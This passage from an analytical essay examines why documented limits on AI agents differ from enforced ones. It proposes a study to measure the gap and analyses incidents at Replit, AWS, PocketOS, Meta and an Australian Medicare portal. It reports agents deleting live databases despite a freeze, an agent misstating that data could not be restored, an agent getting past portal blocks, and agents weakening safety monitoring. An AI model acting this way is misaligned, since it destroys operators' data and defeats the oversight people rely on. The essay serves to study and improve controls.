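Laboratory experiments, by contrast, test a control many times and count the failures, but the company is imaginary. In the airline test by Yu and colleagues, a gate cut the share of an agent's changes that broke a written policy from about two-thirds to under 3%. This directly measures how far a written rule and an enforced one can differ, but only for one small model and one simulated airline. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved the dangerous command it planted, so a company could truthfully tell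 a survey that "a person approves every action" and still have a weak control.

The surveys probably understate the gap, because managers can mistakenly believe that a limit is enforced. For example, a manager might report an enforced approval limit when the check covers only orders placed through the web page and the agent places its orders another way. Vendors' surveys may also have the opposite bias, because they ask questions that make governance look worse than it is. But most of those questions are about how mature or confident a company feels, so they wouldn't offset managers' mistaken beliefs about particular limits.

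### A study that would measure the gap

A better study would test whether documented limits are enforced. Researchers could choose 100 companies at random and find their agents in the permission tables of the ordering, payment and customer systems, since a company's own inventory may be incomplete. They would pick three agents at each company and four documented limits for each agent, for a total of 1,200 limits. Each limit would have to be specific enough to test, such as "no order above EUR 5,000 without approval".

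For each limit, independent testers would do three things:

1. Record what the company's documents promise, and ask its managers whether the limit is enforced.
2. Attempt a forbidden action through every route the agent can use, with the agent's own account and without telling the platform team when.
3. Compare the previous 90 days of the control's log with the records of the systems the agent acted on.

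The gap would then be the share of documented limits that failed the attempt or the comparison. The researchers should report each kind of failure separately, because a missing check and an interrupted one need different fixes.

Comparing the managers' answers from the first step with the test results would make existing surveys more useful. Suppose managers say that 800 of the 1,200 limits are enforced, and testing confirms 500 of those. A manager's "yes" would then be right about five times in eight, and readers could lower the enforcement rates reported in later surveys accordingly.

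The 1,200 results would not be independent, because a company with one broken gate may fail on all of its limits. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample to an effective size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

n is the number of limits, m is the number tested at each company, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a company, from 0 to 1. With 1,200 limits, 12 per company and a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample is about 279. If half of the limits held, the estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a 20% gap from a 50% gap.

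Refusals to take part would distort the estimate much more than sampling error, and companies that expect to fail have the most reason to refuse. Suppose the researchers invite 400 companies, 100 agree, and 70% of their limits hold. The true figure for all 400 would be 17.5% if none of the limits held at the 300 that refused, and 92.5% if all of them did.

In banking, a supervisor could avoid most of this problem by including the tests in its ordinary examinations and publishing totals without naming banks. With two testers spending a week at each company, 100 companies would take about 1,000 working days, or four to five years of work for one person. No supervisor has the same power over a furniture maker, but external auditors already test purchasing controls at many listed companies. If audit firms recorded whether an agent or an employee placed each order they examined, they could pool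 the results and produce a first estimate outside finance without relying on volunteers.

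## Why do documented controls fail in practice?

Until somebody runs that study, the best evidence of how controls fail in real systems comes from incidents that customers, journalists or the companies have made public. Three have enough published detail to trace a control from the rule to the running system: the deletion of a database on the software platform Replit, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, and an OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian government website.

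### The code freeze on Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with Replit, where users describe the software they want to an AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. But the agent deleted the live database, with its data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

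The freeze existed only as text that the agent read. SaaStr says it warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and that nobody could enforce a true freeze on Replit's platform. The application also kept experiments and live data in a single database, which SaaStr says it never suspected. As a result, a destructive command that the agent ran during development work reached the live records.

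The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it by hand. The agent also wrote that it had panicked, but an agent's account of its own behavior is weak evidence. Its access to the live database is better evidence because other people can check it.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and live data, better ways to restore lost data, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making any. SaaStr welcomed these measures but noted that a planning mode would still not enforce a freeze.

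Replit's current documentation describes a firmer limit. The agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. Publishing a new version applies any structural changes to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The agent's work can therefore still delete live data if the user approves a change without reading the warning.

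The fix reached some older applications much later. When a user copied an application under the earlier system, the copy kept using the original's database. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

### The disputed outage at Amazon Web Services

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had played a part in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

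Amazon blames the interruption on "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The *Financial Times* reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

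Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree mostly about whether to blame the AI, but they give similar accounts of the control. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever ran them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but users configure which actions it may take.

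Companies restrict permissions to limit the damage from a bad decision, whether a person or an AI agent makes it. Amazon is right that a person with the permissions Kiro used could have deleted the environment. But if those permissions were wider than anyone expected, the control had failed before Kiro started work.

Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and trained its staff. According to The Decoder, these measures do not fit well with Amazon's explanation of user error. They are reasonably consistent with it if the error was in who had access, though they also suggest that the fault went beyond one engineer.

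### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI was running the third agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme.

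A control on that portal refused some of the agent's requests, but in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the agent "found a way around those blocks". OpenAI later explained that the model had sent instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and made the server run them. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the government described the impact as relatively minor.

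It took much longer for people to find out and respond than it took the agent to get in.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI e-mails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
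| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, find the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The agency's staff found the e-mail in what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. It had been there for 35 and a half hours, so a sweep on Thursday afternoon should have caught it. Either that sweep missed it or nobody did one, which an auditor would call a failure of operating effectiveness.

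Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, and the company had wanted more facts before it told anyone. He now thinks it is better to notify people with partial information.

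The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately, review its agents' testing back to November 2025, and monitor new models more closely during training. The responsible Australian minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including a new AI safety regulator and mandatory reporting of breaches within a fixed time.

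### Four kinds of failure

#### The rule was only an instruction

Lemkin's freeze is the plainest case. *Gone in 9 seconds*, in *Information Age*, describes a similar one at PocketOS, an American company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, says a coding agent deleted the company's live data and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the agent's project settings, and the agent later listed the ones it had broken. One would expect this from Yu and colleagues' airline experiment, in which the agent often broke a policy in its instructions.

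#### Permissions were wider than anyone had approved

Amazon itself says the deletion at AWS happened because the agent had too much access. The other two deletions had the same cause. In one, the agent ignored a freeze, but it could not have harmed the database without write access. In the other, PocketOS lost its data because the agent found an access key that allowed deletion. Crane says the key was unrelated to the agent's task.

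Instructions get most of the attention after an incident, perhaps because the agent's apology attracts press coverage. But a firmer instruction leaves the agent's permission in place. Replit's repair is the most convincing of the three because separating the two databases dealt with the permission.

#### The control covered one system while the action crossed several

The PocketOS agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, which should have kept it away from live data. But the key it used worked at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's storage, and one deletion there removed a storage area that held both the live data and the latest backups. The most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. Crane blames Railway for not asking for confirmation, and the makers of the coding tool for overselling its safeguards. Those complaints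 may be fair, but PocketOS could have learned from Railway's documentation where its backups were.

Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes how, in March 2026, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and when another employee followed it, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see for almost two hours.

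Meta replied that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that nobody had mishandled user data. This is accurate about the software. But denying an agent permission to change access settings does not stop it from persuading an employee to change them, so the employee's change also needed a check.

#### The control worked, but nobody acted on the warning

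The Medicare portal refused some of the agent's requests, and in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese says the investigation will examine why government systems missed the breach. Refusing a request blocks only that request, unless somebody notices that the same visitor is still trying. The warning was also slow, because OpenAI had a record of the breach for at least 29 days before its e-mail, which then waited a day and a half. At the purchasing agent's pace, about 600 more orders would go out in a day and a half.

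Warnings also depend on the monitor staying on. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

All four failures could happen in the company with the purchasing agent, and none would need an unusual model.

| Failure | Where it happened | The same failure with the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was only an instruction | Replit, PocketOS | The finance director announces a spending freeze in December, and someone adds it to the agent's instructions |
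| Permissions were too wide | AWS, Replit, PocketOS | The agent runs under the head of purchasing's account, which can also edit the vendor list |
| The control covered one system | PocketOS, Meta | The agent tells an employee that a vendor is approved, and the employee orders by telephone |
| Nobody acted on the warning | Medicare | The nightly check reports forty identical orders to the mailbox of someone who left in May |

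The failure of the spending freeze is easy to fix. The platform team can withdraw the agent's permission to create orders until 2 January, and restoring it takes minutes. The telephone order is harder to prevent, because the employee needs permission to order. The best the company can do may be to make the ordering system check employees' orders against the vendor list too.

### Why organisations let the gap open

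Engineers have known for years how to fix each of these failures, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Older work in sociology and accounting offers two arguments that organisations have reasons to leave such gaps open. A simpler explanation is that companies deployed agents before they built the controls.

#### Rules that exist to look proper

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan published *Institutionalized Organizations*, an article about why organisations have so many departments, plans and procedures that seem to have little effect on daily work. They argued that organisations adopt formal structures because laws, professions and public opinion treat them as proper, as well as to coordinate work, which was the usual explanation. For example, having a safety department makes a company look responsible, which brings it customers, money and some protection from blame, whether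 or not the department makes anything safer.

Rules that an organisation adopts to appear legitimate often get in the way of the work. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations cope by decoupling, which means keeping the formal rule while letting people do the job another way. Decoupling lasts only if nobody looks too closely, so managers avoid inspection and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are following the rule.

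On this view, a company would write an AI policy because regulators and customers expect one, and would have little reason to check whether its gate runs. This fits the British financial firms, nearly all of which had AI policies while only about half monitored their systems after launch. But the same gap would appear if the firms had written their policies first and were still building the monitoring. If delay is the cause, the gap should close over time, whereas decoupling predicts that it will stay open and that people will avoid measuring it.

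The Replit case doesn't fit Meyer and Rowan's account at all, because Lemkin wasn't trying to impress anyone with the freeze and badly wanted it to work. The AWS case fits in one respect, since "broader permissions than expected" describes people who trusted that access was narrow without checking.

In 2025 Australia's national audit office examined how Services Australia handles clients' privacy, an area with written deadlines. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. The agency had also not documented how it would check that its handling of serious breaches complied with the law, which looks a lot like avoiding inspection.

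But overload could explain the missed deadlines just as well. Privacy incidents at the agency rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25, so staff who took the deadline seriously might still have missed it.

#### Audits of the paperwork

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread through Britain's schools, hospitals and government departments. The quality of teaching or medical care is difficult and expensive to judge directly, so auditors examined each organisation's own system for controlling quality. Organisations learned to produce the records these audits needed, and could then pass an audit because of those records.

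Power saw two ways auditing can fail. It can stay separate from the work and have no effect on it, which is what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Or the work can change to suit whatever auditors can check. Power also observed that people rarely doubt auditing after a failure and usually ask for more of it.

The accounts of the Replit and AWS incidents don't involve auditors, so they can't confirm the main argument. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps for agent boundaries support it better, because a company could satisfy them without anyone testing a boundary. The Australian audit is evidence against it, because the auditors counted how many breaches the agency had handled on time, and such a count can reveal failures even when an organisation's paperwork is in perfect order.

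Power's remark about the response to failure applies more clearly to Amazon's retail business, which also had a series of outages. In March 2026, it began to require a senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Senior engineers will no doubt catch some faults, but a signature is easy for an auditor to count and doesn't show how carefully the engineer read the change.

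#### Agents that arrived before their controls

The plainer explanation, that the safeguards are not yet fully developed, has the most direct evidence. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for Amazon's retail engineers. The note listed, among the factors behind the outages, new uses of generative AI whose "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports Amazon's position that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause. Even so, Amazon had told its own engineers in an internal note that the safeguards were incomplete.

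Amazon's leaders were also pushing staff to use the tools. They set a goal of 80% using them weekly and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Monitoring has fallen behind elsewhere too. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that methods for monitoring agents at the scale companies now deploy them are not yet mature. They report that the share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Logging every step is expensive, several companies hold the records and do not share them, and the people who review alerts already have too many. Monitoring late can also be expensive. OpenAI's search for past misbehaviour covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according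 to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

In these incidents, the controls were available and the organisations had put other work first. The explanation is therefore wrong if taken literally to mean that nobody could have built the controls in time. Engineers separated test data from live data long before AI agents existed, and Replit announced the separation within three days once it had a reason to. AWS normally required a second approval for changes like Kiro's. The Medicare portal's weakness was in an ageing system, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so a human attacker could probably have exploited the weakness too.

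Incentives explain that order fairly well. Amazon's managers could see the adoption figure every week, while a permission that is too wide causes no harm until something uses it. Meyer and Rowan help explain why nobody corrected the order sooner, since a written rule reassures people who might otherwise have asked whether the limit was enforced. Of the three explanations, haste accounts best for Replit and AWS. Decoupling helps most to explain Services Australia's inbox, where OpenAI's e-mail sat unread for a day and a half despite a daily procedure. Power's argument is more useful as a warning about repairs that consist of signatures.

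### What incidents cannot show

These incidents came to light haphazardly. Lemkin posted about Replit on social media, employees talked to a newspaper about AWS, and Meta's incident emerged through internal messages and an incident report. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach itself, and Kwon agreed with the suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" otherwise. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that AI companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, although OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report.

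This selection favours sudden and visible damage. The owner of a deleted database complains within the hour, but an agent that overpays for paper by 2% for a year will probably never appear in a newspaper, even if the loss is larger.

The reports also come mainly from people with something to defend. Amazon and Meta sell or build the tools, and Crane had customers asking about their missing bookings. Investigators will find gaps in any incident because they look for them. Many companies that have had no incident would turn out to have the same wide permissions and neglected inbox, so finding a gap after a loss does not prove that such gaps usually lead to losses.

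News reports cover controls that failed but not those that held, so they can't show which kind of control fails more often. Suppose 10,000 agents work under a freeze that exists only in their instructions, and ten of them break it. Another 100 work under an enforced freeze, and one gets past it through a fault in the enforcement. The newspapers would have ten stories about instructions and one about enforcement, although the enforced freeze failed at ten times the rate (1% against 0.1%). In reality, instructions almost certainly fail more often than enforced controls, but the evidence for that comes from experiments such as the airline test, where the researchers could also count the actions that went well.

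A company can recover part of the missing evidence from its own logs, which record each time the gate refuses an order that would have broken a rule. If the platform team reviews those refusals and notes what the agent was trying to do, the company learns which controls it depends on. Australia's planned mandatory reporting would not supply this evidence, because it covers breaches and other harms, not incidents that were prevented.
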